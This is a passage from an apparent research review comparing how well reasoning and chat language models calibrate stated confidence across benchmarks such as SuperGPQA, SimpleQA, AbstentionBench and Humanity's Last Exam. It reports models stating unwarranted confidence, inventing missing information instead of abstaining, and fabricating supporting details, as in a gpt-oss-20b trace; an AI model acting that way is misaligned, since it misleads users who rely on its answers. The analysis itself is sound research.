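A model with fixed confidence would become badly calibrated again on harder questions, but R1 was less confident on SuperGPQA, where it did worse, than on the LiveBench puzzles. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE. On the LiveBench puzzles, R1 got 89.3% right with an ECE of 0.081, so its mean confidence was at least 81.2%. On SuperGPQA, it got 60.3% right with an ECE of 0.160, so its mean confidence was at most 76.3%. These figures don't give the exact difference in confidence.

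### Lower confidence at the same accuracy

The SuperGPQA results of Yoon and colleagues include a pair of models with equal accuracy, which removes the problem.

| Model | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Non-math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 48.5% | 0.230 | 0.621 | 33.3% | 0.431 | 0.522 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.2% | 0.115 | 0.677 | 40.1% | 0.245 | 0.537 |
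| Skywork-OR1-32B | 64.2% | 0.088 | 0.647 | 42.8% | 0.186 | 0.593 |
| QwQ | 65.8% | 0.118 | 0.664 | 44.8% | 0.256 | 0.581 |
| GLM-4 (chat) | 60.9% | 0.208 | 0.681 | 40.2% | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| GLM-Z1 | 66.9% | 0.112 | 0.633 | 40.2% | 0.327 | 0.572 |
| EXAONE-3.5 (chat) | 34.3% | 0.336 | 0.590 | 23.8% | 0.494 | 0.567 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 57.1% | 0.205 | 0.645 | 30.9% | 0.396 | 0.542 |

On the non-mathematical questions, GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 both got 40.2% right, but GLM-Z1's ECE was 0.133 lower, at 0.327, and its Brier score was 0.348 compared with 0.459 for GLM-4. Since accuracy was the same, the improvement must have come from better stated confidence. GLM-Z1 was still very overconfident. At 40% accuracy, its ECE is compatible with a mean confidence of up to 73%.

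R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also seems to have stated lower confidence on these questions than its chat counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B. Its accuracy was 7 points higher and its ECE was 0.186 lower. Its mean confidence could have been at most 65%, compared with at most 76% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Yet when Zeng and colleagues tested the same two models on their own sample of SuperGPQA, the limit rose from 76% to 83%. The samples differ, since the second study's sample mixes mathematics with other subjects. The prompt probably matters more, because R1-Distill tends to state lower confidence when asked for labels, which Yoon and colleagues used, than when asked for numbers. Whether a distilled model is more cautious than a chat model on science questions may therefore depend on the prompt.

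MMLU-Pro is easier, and the non-reasoning models already had low ECE on its mathematics questions. The reasoning models' ECE there was slightly higher, at 0.105 for R1-Distill against 0.094 for Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.072 for GLM-Z1 against 0.067 for GLM-4. R1-Distill was still more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, with 78.5% correct against 66.9%. On the other MMLU-Pro questions, the reasoning models were much better calibrated. R1-Distill's ECE was 0.039 against 0.230 for Qwen2.5-32B, and its accuracy was 9 points higher. GLM-Z1's ECE was half of GLM-4's, though its accuracy was only 3 points higher.

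### What the added reinforcement learning changed

Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement from chat model to distilled model to RL model as "progressive" and "laddered". They also conclude that the benefit of RL extends beyond the subject a model was trained on, because DeepCoder, trained on code, and Skywork, trained on mathematics, both had a lower ECE than their distilled parents on all four reasoning sets. The table shows how much each measure changed from parent to RL model.

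| Questions | DeepCoder: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Skywork: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | +0.110 | −0.120 | +0.026 | −0.144 | −0.057 | +0.115 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +0.021 | −0.019 | +0.042 | +0.010 | −0.043 | −0.008 |
| SuperGPQA | +0.007 | −0.008 | −0.006 | +0.023 | −0.054 | +0.006 |
| LiveBench | +0.040 | −0.043 | +0.031 | +0.114 | −0.078 | +0.099 |

On every set, DeepCoder's ECE fell by the same amount as its accuracy rose, to within 0.01. This would be expected if the coding RL had made the model slightly more accurate and left its average confidence unchanged. Its improvements on the two science sets are also tiny, since a gain of 0.019 on 198 questions is about four questions.

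Skywork differs in that its ECE on AIME fell even though it solved fewer problems than its parent (51.3% against 65.7%). Lower accuracy would tend to raise ECE, so Skywork's confidence must have become more appropriate. If the distilled parent was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 90%, and Skywork's was at most 70%. Zeng and colleagues don't explain the fall in accuracy, which amounts to about nine of the sixty problems. On the two science sets, Skywork's ECE fell by more than its accuracy rose, which suggests its mean confidence dropped by about 3 points.

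Yoon and colleagues tested the same parent, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and the same RL model, Skywork, which they call OR1-Preview. Their results partly confirm this. Skywork had a lower ECE than its parent on all four mathematics and science sets, but its AUROC was better only on the non-mathematical questions. On the mathematics questions, the subject of its RL, AUROC fell from 0.677 to 0.647 on SuperGPQA and from 0.842 to 0.824 on MMLU-Pro. So in both studies this model's training lowered ECE but had no consistent effect on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

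The DeepCoder results suggest that correctness-only RL hardly changes confidence, while the Skywork results suggest that it does somewhat. The two RL models differ in size, training subject and developer, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

On AIME, AUROC rises from 0.798 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.942 for R1. Higher accuracy with the same confidence on every answer cannot explain this rise, because it would leave AUROC at 0.5. The higher AUROC suggests that R1 is better at detecting when it has failed.

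Long reasoning may help a model give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. On the science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer thinking traces went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, most clearly in R1. A trace that runs on without reaching a satisfactory answer is a sign that the model is struggling, and a model that lowers its confidence in response will rank its answers better.

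Higher accuracy can raise AUROC even when stated confidence doesn't change. Suppose two models each state 90% confidence on the same twenty ordinary-looking problems and 60% on the same ten difficult-looking ones. The weaker model solves seven of the twenty and none of the ten, so its accuracy is 23% and its AUROC is 0.72. The stronger model solves all twenty and none of the ten, so its AUROC is 1. It looks better at judging itself only because the problems it solves are the ones that looked ordinary.

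Some of R1's gain could come from better answers. One could check this by scoring V3's stated confidences against R1's right and wrong answers. If they predicted R1's successes nearly as well as R1's own confidences did, better answers would account for most of the gain. Skywork's result on AIME is harder to explain this way, because its AUROC rose by 0.115 while its accuracy fell.

The gains also vary widely by benchmark. R1's AUROC exceeded V3's by 0.144 on AIME and 0.212 on LiveBench, but only by 0.074 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.012 on SuperGPQA. On SuperGPQA, all eight models that Zeng and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.597 and 0.665, although their accuracy ranged from 29% to 60%. R1's ECE there was less than half of V3's, but its confidence was hardly better for identifying wrong answers. The difference between benchmarks may arise because a model can often check a candidate answer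 to a mathematics problem or logic puzzle against the problem's conditions, while many science questions depend on remembered facts that more thinking cannot check. Neither study tested this explanation.

Distillation probably did not make it harder to spot models' mistakes, as Zeng and colleagues suggest it did. They report that it often lowered AUPRC-N, a measure of how well low confidence picks out wrong answers. But AUPRC-N tends to fall whenever accuracy rises, because random confidence scores about the share of answers that are wrong. On AIME, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.959, where random confidence would score about 0.90, and its distilled counterpart scored 0.753, where random confidence would score about 0.34. Compared with chance, the distilled model's confidence was much better at picking out wrong answers.

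### Where the chat models ranked their answers better

The chat model had a higher AUROC than its reasoning counterpart in three of the 36 settings that Yoon and colleagues tested. GLM-4 scored higher than GLM-Z1 on the mathematics questions in SuperGPQA (0.681 versus 0.633) and MMLU-Pro (0.794 versus 0.783). EXAONE-3.5 scored higher than EXAONE-Deep on the non-mathematics questions in SuperGPQA (0.567 versus 0.542).

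Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' tendency to lower their stated confidence from 95% to 85% when the answer they worked out is not among the options, which gives many of their wrong answers lower confidence. They call the result an "unearned advantage".

The explanation fits mathematics well, because a calculated number is either among the options or not, but it fits EXAONE's non-mathematical questions less obviously. It also doesn't explain why the reasoning models did not benefit from the same options. A reasoning model whose answer is missing may rework the problem until it reaches a listed answer, removing the evidence of a mistake. The chat models' advantage is useful on multiple-choice questions, where a missing answer is good evidence of a mistake, but it would disappear on questions without options.

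Two of the three exceptions, with gaps of 0.011 and 0.025, are also small enough to be chance. When Yoon and colleagues resampled their factual questions five times for two of the models, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.009 to 0.022. By that standard, some of the reasoning models' advantages could also be chance, such as R1-Distill's 0.537 against 0.522. The Brier scores are more consistent, with the reasoning model scoring lower in all 24 mathematics and science settings, although higher accuracy accounts for some of that.

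### The count of 33 out of 36

Yoon and colleagues report 33 wins and describe a win as a better result on every measure of calibration, but their figures support that count only for the Brier score and AUROC. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a slightly worse ECE than its chat counterpart on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, so the count is 32 when ECE is included.

The preprint also gives identical results for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. All 24 figures, for accuracy and three calibration measures on six question sets, agree to three decimals. Two different models would not produce this, so one row must be a copy of the other. The results are probably QwQ's, because Qwen3 in thinking mode got 74.2% of the TriviaQA questions right in both of two tests with other reply formats, against 76.8% in the duplicated row. Yoon and colleagues kept the figure of 33 out of 36 in the abstract of the version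 published at NeurIPS 2025.

Without the duplicated row, the reasoning models do better in 27 of 30 settings on the Brier score and AUROC, or 26 of 30 with ECE included, which is nearly the same proportion as before. But the 30 settings are not independent tests, since three of the five remaining reasoning models share one chat counterpart, and one of those three, Skywork, is derived from another, R1-Distill.

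If the row belongs to QwQ, the preprint has no valid result for Qwen3's thinking mode on mathematics or science. This is the more serious problem because Yoon and colleagues used Qwen3, whose two modes share the same weights, to argue that better calibration comes from the thinking rather than from other differences between models.

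## The same comparison on open-domain factual questions

Open-domain factual questions are short questions on any subject that a model answers from memory, such as who founded an institution. The two studies that found lower expected calibration error (ECE) for reasoning models on science and mathematics got opposite results on these questions. Both compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with its distilled reasoning version, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Yoon and colleagues found that the distilled model had a much lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.042 against 0.129), while Zeng and colleagues found that it had a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623).

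### Prompts, decoding and difficulty

The set-ups differ in at least four ways. Both models got about 72% of the TriviaQA questions right but only 5% to 7% of the SimpleQA questions. Yoon and colleagues used confidence labels and forced the distilled model to reason about its confidence, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage and left unattempted questions out of the ECE.

Yoon and colleagues repeated their test, this time having models write a probability directly, which is close to the percentage prompt, so the table includes both ways of asking.

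| Questions | Confidence given as | Accuracy, chat | Accuracy, distilled | ECE, chat | ECE, distilled | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Label | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 | −0.087 |
| NonambigQA | Label | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 | −0.102 |
| TriviaQA | Probability | 72.0% | 72.1% | 0.195 | 0.184 | −0.011 |
| NonambigQA | Probability | 52.4% | 47.7% | 0.374 | 0.380 | +0.006 |
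| FreshQA | Percentage | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 | +0.045 |
| SimpleQA | Percentage | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 | +0.079 |

Most of the improvement that Yoon and colleagues found for this pair comes from how the models were asked to state their confidence. When the models give a number directly, the distilled model's advantage shrinks to 0.011 on TriviaQA and disappears on NonambigQA. The labels seem to make the distilled model more cautious, and they affect the chat model less. On TriviaQA, switching from labels to numbers raises the upper limit on mean confidence from 77% to 91% for the distilled model but only from 85% to 92% for the chat model.

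This also holds for the other models. When they stated their confidence as a number, the reasoning model had the lower ECE in all four pairs on TriviaQA but in only one of four on NonambigQA. Its AUROC was higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. So reasoning models are still better at ranking their factual answers when the prompt changes, but their advantage in matching confidence to accuracy mostly disappears.

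The two studies' results differ less on ranking. Zeng and colleagues found that the distilled model had a higher AUROC than the chat model on FreshQA (0.769 against 0.732) and almost the same AUROC on SimpleQA (0.611 against 0.615).

The forced reasoning about confidence cannot explain the contradiction, because removing it raised the distilled model's ECE on TriviaQA by only about 0.02. Random sampling, which Zeng and colleagues used and Yoon and colleagues mostly did not, explains little either. When Yoon and colleagues sampled at Zeng and colleagues' temperature of 0.6, the distilled model's ECE was 0.070 on TriviaQA and 0.194 on NonambigQA.

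The effect of difficulty is harder to assess. In the four rows where models wrote a number or percentage, the distilled model compares worse as the questions get harder. But the two hardest sets come from a different study, which also dropped unattempted questions. Their content differs too, since FreshQA includes questions with false premises and questions whose answers change over time.

The difficulty of SimpleQA explains why both models have such a high ECE on it, but not why the distilled model does worse than the chat model. Yoon and colleagues found that the distilled model rarely stated less than 55% confidence. A model that never states less than 55% can be well calibrated at 72% accuracy, but at 7% accuracy its ECE is at least 0.48.

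### Questions that only one model attempted

Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 of the 4,926 questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, or about half. The distilled model declined 76, and Skywork-OR1-32B, its RL-trained successor, declined 63. The number of declined questions also fell from 1,136 to about 100 for the 14-billion-parameter models, and from 480 for DeepSeek-V3 to 81 for DeepSeek-R1.

One possible reason is that the distilled Qwen models started from a base model that had never learned to decline questions. Zeng and colleagues tested this with two distilled models that started from chat models, and both declined just as rarely. OpenThinker2-32B declined 43 questions. R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 78, while its chat counterpart declined 1,107.

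Because Zeng and colleagues dropped unattempted questions, their ECE figures compare models on different questions. The chat model attempted roughly half of SimpleQA and probably declined the questions it was least likely to get right. From the published counts and accuracies, it must have got between 10% and 13% of its attempted questions right, compared with 5% of the full set. The distilled model attempted nearly everything and got about 7% right. Lower accuracy on the attempted questions accounts for between 0.03 and 0.05 of the 0.079 rise in ECE. If both models were overconfident throughout, the rest comes from higher stated confidence.

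Zeng and colleagues also compared the models on only the questions that both kinds of model attempted. They separately scored the questions that the chat model declined and the reasoning model answered. The table combines results from SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Models | Questions | Chat: accuracy | ECE | Distilled: accuracy | ECE | RL: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Both attempted | 12.5% | 0.598 | 10.5% | 0.692 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
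| 32B | Both attempted | 17.4% | 0.591 | 17.5% | 0.640 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek | Both attempted | 27.5% | 0.496 | – | – | 34.6% | 0.317 |
| 14B | Chat model declined | – | – | 2.4% | 0.718 | 2.8% | 0.690 |
| 32B | Chat model declined | – | – | 3.7% | 0.717 | 3.2% | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek | Chat model declined | – | – | – | – | 11.4% | 0.371 |

On the questions that both attempted, the 32B chat and distilled models are equally accurate, but the distilled model's ECE is 0.049 higher, so abstention explains only part of the gap on SimpleQA. Since accuracy is the same, the distilled model must have stated higher confidence, by about 5 points if both were overconfident throughout.

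Dropping the declined questions also gives the chat model no credit for declining them. If each refusal counted as a wrong answer given at 0% confidence, the chat model's ECE on all of SimpleQA would be roughly 0.3, and the distilled model's would stay near 0.7. Scoring only shared questions measures whether the stated confidence is accurate, while counting refusals measures how often the model misleads a user who asks it every question.

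The change in behaviour matters more to such a user than the change in ECE. Combining the counts with the published accuracies gives approximate totals for the two sets.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (chat) | 2,492 | 440 | 2,000 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 76 | 530 | 4,300 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 63 | 510 | 4,350 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 480 | 1,240 | 3,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 1,610 | 3,250 |

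The 32B distilled model gave about 90 more right answers than the chat model, but also about 2,300 more wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 gave about 370 more right answers than V3 and almost the same number of wrong ones.

The refusal counts reported by Zeng and colleagues are not clear evidence for their suggestion that small reasoning models are less able to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The prompt asked for a "best guess", so a model that answers every question is following the instruction better than one that declines half of them. The 32B chat model also declined more than twice as often as the 14B one although their SimpleQA accuracy was similar, so the number of refusals depends on more than what a model knows. OpenAI reported that o1 declined more SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o, so not all reasoning models decline less.

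The data rule out forced confidence reasoning and sampling as the main cause of the contradiction. The prompt explains most of the improvement on TriviaQA, and abstention explains part of the deterioration on SimpleQA. The data cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of other differences between the question sets. To separate them, researchers would need to run SimpleQA with the ten labels, or run both sets with the same prompt and the same treatment of refusals.

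### Reinforcement learning and model size

Zeng and colleagues describe a "U-shaped" pattern on factual questions, in which distillation worsens calibration and reinforcement learning partly restores it. The size of the recovery differs between their two model families. On SimpleQA, DeepCoder-14B recovered very little, with an ECE of 0.705 against 0.719 for its distilled parent and 0.625 for the chat model. Skywork recovered almost completely, with an ECE of 0.624 against 0.702 for its parent and 0.623 for the chat model. The pattern was the same on FreshQA. On the questions that both kinds of model attempted, Skywork and its parent were about equally accurate, so Skywork must have stated lower confidence.

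Yoon and colleagues did not find this recovery when they tested the same Skywork model. Its ECE was slightly higher than its parent's on both TriviaQA (0.052 against 0.042) and NonambigQA (0.219 against 0.195). These differences could be chance, because the parent's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.014 to 0.021 when they resampled the questions. The model probably did not improve on its parent because the parent was already cautious when it chose from labels, which left little overconfidence to correct.

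DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3 on both SimpleQA (ECE of 0.324 against 0.515) and FreshQA (0.299 against 0.356). On the questions that both attempted, R1's accuracy was 7 points higher and its ECE was 0.179 lower, so higher accuracy explains less than half of the improvement in calibration. R1's mean confidence on these questions was at most 66%. V3's was about 77% if it was overconfident throughout, which is likely because it got only 27.5% of them right. On AIME, by contrast, R1's advantage came almost entirely from higher accuracy.

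R1 also seems to have stated lower confidence on the questions that V3 declined. Its mean confidence on them was at most 49%, though it got only 11.4% right. The 32B distilled model's confidence was far less sensitive to whether the chat model had declined a question. Its accuracy fell from 17.5% on shared questions to 3.7% on declined ones, while the upper limit on its mean confidence fell only from about 82% to 75%.

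It is unclear whether R1's advantage comes from its size or its training. R1 is much larger than the other reasoning models, and it was trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating another model's traces at length. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models' advantage on NonambigQA grew with model size, which suggests that size matters. R1's advantage on SimpleQA disappears when a second prompt asks for the confidence.

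### Questions that no model can answer

A model may decline a SimpleQA question because it doesn't know the answer. Other questions have no definite answer, for example because they leave out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets to test whether models recognize such questions. It contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, including false premises, facts that have changed since training, matters of opinion and missing context. One question gives a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much of the drug to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question.

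The main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model declined to answer, asked for clarification or expressed uncertainty. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, a model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were on average 24% worse at abstaining. They were worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were trained on, and often invented information missing from the questions. Their thinking traces expressed more uncertainty than the chat models' responses, but their final answers were definite. A system prompt describing when to decline raised abstention in both kinds of model.

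Both reasoning models in this comparison learned by imitation, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues test its effect more directly with Tülu 3, a series of models from successive stages of training, each continuing from the previous one. Abstention recall generally improved during fine-tuning on example responses and on human preferences, except on questions with missing context. It then fell after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. One reason to expect such a fall is that rewarding only success makes an attempt that will probably fail better than declining, as Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*.

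Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with newer models from six families. They used questions from AbstentionBench and grade-school mathematics problems with one number removed, and their prompt warned that information might be missing. The gap between answering well and abstaining well was larger for reasoning models than for their chat versions. Part of the difference could come from better answering, which widens the gap even if abstention doesn't get worse.

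In their analysis of the thinking traces, models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter and then kept going. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but still don't decline to answer. So part of the failure seems to be that models recognize the problem but don't refuse. Tsvilodub and colleagues also showed that reinforcement learning need not cause this failure. When they trained four reasoning models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and rewarded correct refusals as well as correct answers, abstention improved in all four.

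### Why checking helps more in mathematics than in recall

A model can often check a mathematical result by substituting it into the original equation or by deriving it another way. Suppose two independent derivations are each right 70% of the time, and wrong results are spread evenly over ten values. Both are right with probability 0.49, and both give the same wrong result with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.009. When the two results agree, they are therefore right about 98% of the time. When they disagree, the model has good reason to lower its stated confidence.

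When a model answers from memory, its second attempt often draws on the same memory as the first. If it has stored the wrong date, it will tend to produce that date again. In the extreme case, both attempts always agree, and the chance of being right stays at 70%. The model has no equation to test the date against, so it can check the date only by looking it up.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, make a formal version of this argument. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which a model cannot infer from general patterns. Thinking at length only processes what the trained model already contains. In the notation of information theory, let $A$ be the right answer to question $c$, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $Y$ everything the model writes:

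$$I(A; Y \mid c) \;\le\; I(A; \theta \mid c)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A trace of any length cannot reveal more about the birthday than the weights do. This limit doesn't matter in mathematics, because the problem determines the answer and the model only has to compute it. The inequality limits accuracy but not calibration, so a model with no information about a birthday could still state 1% confidence.

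Zhao and colleagues found a possible reason why reasoning often doesn't improve calibration on factual questions. They describe a trace in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, tried to recall when a researcher received an honour. It began with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended "fairly sure" of the wrong date. Invented details make an answer look better supported without adding independent evidence.

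The AUROC figures fit this explanation. DeepSeek-R1's AUROC was 0.144 higher than V3's on AIME but only 0.010 higher on SimpleQA. The 32B distilled model's AUROC was 0.118 higher than the chat model's on AIME but 0.004 lower on SimpleQA. However, AIME and SimpleQA differ in more than whether answers can be checked, and no study has varied that factor alone.

Thinking can still help with recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B simple factual questions with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, all three were more likely to produce the right answer at least once in up to 100 attempts. Even replacing the trace with repetitions of "Let me think." raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on a corrected subset of SimpleQA from 20.6% to 26.2%, so some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Much of the rest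 came from related facts in the trace, which seem to help the model retrieve the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also argues that thinking mainly helps models retrieve facts they already store. This is compatible with the limit described by Zhao and colleagues, which concerns what the weights contain, not how much of it a model can retrieve without thinking.

Related facts can also serve as a check, though a weaker one than in mathematics. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked who set up the Athenian council of 500. The model recalled that Solon had introduced a council of 400 and that Pericles came later, and it became more confident in the right answer, Cleisthenes. Such a check works only if the related facts are true. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to verify the facts in each trace and found that traces containing false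 ones were much more likely to end in a wrong answer. This may be another reason the distilled model does better on TriviaQA than on SimpleQA, since a model is likely to remember more true facts about a well-known subject than about an obscure one.

Current training may also leave models reasoning poorly when they recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step gave small but consistent gains on TriviaQA and the similar Natural Questions dataset, but not on mathematics. For gpt-oss-20b, the gains were 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The models evidently did not reason about factual questions as well as they could by default. Reinforcement learning on such questions improved their recall.

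## Calibration of commercial models in benchmarks and developers' reports

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models, so outside researchers cannot compare these models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. They have to rely on the scores that developers and benchmark makers publish for the finished models. A few of these publications report calibration as well as accuracy.

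### SimpleQA, o1-preview and GPT-4o

In an early comparison, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested chat models and two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview (an early release of o1), on SimpleQA. They introduced this benchmark of 4,326 questions in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% |
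| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 0.9% | 90.5% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 28.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

Out of every hundred questions, o1-preview gave about 13 fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, because it declined about 8 more and answered 4 to 5 more correctly. The smaller o1-mini gave no more correct answers than GPT-4o-mini, and it gave fewer wrong ones only because it declined more often. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite in open models, where the reasoning versions almost stopped declining.

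The value of declining a question depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues suggest a score of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds p/(1 + p). With p = 1, o1-preview scores best among the eight models they tested, at −5.4 per hundred questions against −22.6 for GPT-4o. With p = 9, Claude 3 Sonnet scores best; it declined 75% of the questions and got under 6% right. A model that declined everything would score 0, higher than all eight in both cases.

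To measure calibration, Wei and colleagues asked each model for its "best guess" and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. They sorted the answers into 15 equally wide bins by stated confidence and plotted the accuracy in each bin. All the models were overconfident, with accuracy well below their stated confidence. The larger model of each pair was better calibrated (o1-preview than o1-mini, and GPT-4o than GPT-4o-mini). *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) used the same method on Chinese questions and found the same order within both pairs.

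Wei and colleagues called o1-preview the best calibrated model on a test in which they asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For o1-preview the two were roughly equal. The test grouped answers by exact text, so two wordings of the same answer counted as different, which lowers the measured frequency and can hide some overconfidence. Wei and colleagues did not rank o1-preview against GPT-4o on stated confidence, so its advantage over GPT-4o on this test is not evidence that its stated confidence is better calibrated.

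### The error measure of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, about a quarter of them multiple-choice, in over a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked models for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, then judged the answer and extracted the confidence.

The calibration error they report is the root mean square (RMS) error, calculated with code that Hendrycks and colleagues had published in 2022. The code sorts the answers by confidence and cuts them into bins $B_1, \dots, B_K$ that hold equally many answers. It then squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares over all $N$ answers and takes the root:

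$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half of a model's answers have no gap and the other half have a gap of 0.8, its ECE is 0.40 and its RMS error is 0.57. With the same bins, the RMS error is never lower than the ECE. The result also depends on bin size. Of two later benchmarks that adopted the formula, *AssertBench* (2025) uses 50 answers per bin and *TCSAlgBench* (2026) uses 40. Small bins add noise, which does not cancel out because the gaps are squared. In a bin of 40 answers with a true accuracy of 50%, the measured accuracy varies by about 8 percentage points from chance alone, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS error of about 0.08 on such bins.

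These figures can't be compared with the ECE of Zeng and colleagues or Yoon and colleagues for two further reasons. The judge enters 100% if a response contains no confidence, and the calculation includes declined questions, which Zeng and colleagues left out. A model that declines without giving a number therefore counts as wrong at full confidence.

The second is the selection of questions. Phan and colleagues kept an exact-match question only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had all failed it. This makes a model used in the filter look overconfident even if it is not. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers a hundred questions at 60% confidence and gets sixty right. The filter removes those sixty. On the other forty, the model still states 60% and is almost always wrong, so its calibration error is close to 60 percentage points. Models outside the filter are affected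 less, to the extent that they fail on different questions. Wei and colleagues used a similar but milder filter for SimpleQA, requiring at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models to be wrong.

### Confidence and accuracy from 2025 to 2026

In the first figures, from January 2025, calibration errors ranged from 73 for DeepSeek-R1 to 89 for GPT-4o, where 100 is the worst possible. Models from 2026 have much lower errors, but they also answer far more questions correctly, and higher accuracy by itself lowers the error.

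The two published numbers set limits on a model's mean confidence $\bar{c}$. If the model is overconfident in every bin, each gap lies between 0 and 1, so its square is no larger than the gap itself. This gives a lower limit as well as the usual upper one:

$$\text{acc} + (\text{RMS error})^2 \;\le\; \bar{c} \;\le\; \text{acc} + \text{RMS error}$$

The table applies this to models from three developers. The 2025 figures come from Phan and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from the leaderboard of Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety. They are quoted from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* as it stood on May 1, except those for GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which are from a version of the article with figures dated February 18.

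| Model | Year of figures | Accuracy | RMS error | Possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 2.7% | 89 | 82–92% |
| o1 | 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 77–91% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 56–81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 59–82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 4.1% | 84 | 75–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 56–80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 58–83% |
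| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025 | 4.6% | 88 | 82–93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 72–97% |

Calibration error fell by 37 points from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview while accuracy rose by 42, so the newer model may state as much confidence as the older one and be right more often. OpenAI's models seem to have become more cautious as well as more accurate. GPT-5.4 Pro's average stated confidence was at most about 82%, roughly the lowest that GPT-4o's average can have been. For Anthropic's models, the possible ranges of average confidence overlap too much to tell whether the models became more cautious.

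Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in calibration error. On November 24, 2026, the most accurate of the 55 entries on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39. The second-place entry got 46.5% with an error of 20, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, just behind it, got 46.4% with an error of 51. The second-place entry's mean confidence was at most 67%, and Gemini's was at least 72% if it was overconfident throughout, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in error. In August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed a similar pair, with accuracies of 20.3% and 21.6% and errors of 34 and 72.

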